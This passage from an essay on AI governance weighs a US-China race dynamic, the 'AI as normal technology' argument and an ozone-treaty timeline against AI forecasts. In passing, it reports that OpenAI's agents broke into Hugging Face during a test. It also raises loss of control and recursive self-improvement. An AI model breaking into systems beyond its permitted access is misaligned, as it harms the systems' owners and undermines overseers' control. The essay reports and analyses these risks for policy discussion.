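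Even if leaders paid attention in time, they could make things worse by racing each other. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser also quoted, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China can each develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and going quickly raises the risk of destroying the world. If the United States expects China to go slowly, it can win by going quickly, and if it expects China to go quickly, it must do the same or lose. China faces the same choice, so both may go quickly even though both would prefer that neither did.

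Miller's conclusion depends on how leaders weigh the two outcomes, since racing is attractive only if the better chance of winning seems worth the added chance of catastrophe. In a separate exchange with the philosopher Ken Taylor, Anna Salamon of MIRI pointed out that nobody profits if AI runs away and kills everyone, which gives people a strong incentive to solve the problem together. A leader who believes that AI is powerful but controllable will want to race, while one who believes that the winner could lose control of it has much less reason to. Warnings that convey AI's power but not the risk of losing control could therefore do harm by encouraging a race.

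Both halves already appear in American policy debates. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The Coming AI Backlash* calls the American lead in AI "the priority on which all other national security priorities depend" and treats the technology's unpopularity as a strategic risk. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but when asked about a pause, he worried that China would not pause too.

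So far the race is less intense than Aschenbrenner expected. Commenters on the March 2026 evaluation pointed out that China had no large state push towards general intelligence and was even discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the American government had agreed to sell. Governments in an all-out race probably wouldn't sell such chips to a rival or discourage importing them.

### AI as a normal technology

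The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think leaders face an emergency. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it and people have to change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to give institutions time to adapt.

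They also think emergency measures would do harm of their own, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments would concentrate power, weaken competition and leave other people with fewer tools to defend themselves. They prefer to make society more resilient through better cyber-defence, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. An article at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, makes a related argument, citing the red scares and the domino theory as cases where fear led the United States into some of its worst policies. The Commerce Department's hasty order against Anthropic, which shut out even the company's own foreign staff, is some evidence for this view.

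Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Recursive self-improvement would likewise need only a few companies to change how they work, and AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026. Rapid growth in revenue suggests that adoption is faster than it was for electricity, although companies can buy AI long before they reorganise around it.

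The two sides could still agree on many measures, such as incident reporting and independent checks, which are useful if AI is a normal technology and more useful if it isn't. They disagree mainly about pauses and limits on development, where acting too early has real drawbacks and the harm from acting too late may be irreversible.

### The ozone timetable applied to AI

Whether leaders have enough time depends on how fast both politics and AI move. The first warning about CFCs came in June 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years and three months later. If a treaty on frontier AI took as long after the extinction statement of May 2023, governments would sign it in August 2036.

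A treaty in 2036 would be well ahead of the forecast in the survey of AI researchers that the Lawfare article relies on, which gave full automation of human labour a 50% chance only by the 2100s. But the survey dates from 2023, and most forecasts have since moved earlier. In February 2026, according to the two-year scorecard, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, three years before the treaty. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a much earlier date. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, the treaty would be about nine years late.

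A faster precedent might not be enough either. American biologists had binding guidelines 23 months after Paul Berg's letter. The same delay, counted from Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026, would end in October 2028.

These forecasts are not firm deadlines. The *AI 2027* timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened again early in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made only a slight further change, but the timelines had shortened sharply by November. The revisions gave some support to a leader who dismissed the forecasts in 2025. But a government that waits for the forecasts to settle may have no time left to write a rule.

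The political delay can also be shorter if a draft is ready in advance, as it was for ozone in 1987. The international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute plans to propose in December could serve as such a draft. If those standards are specific enough to become law, governments could act much faster once they decide to.
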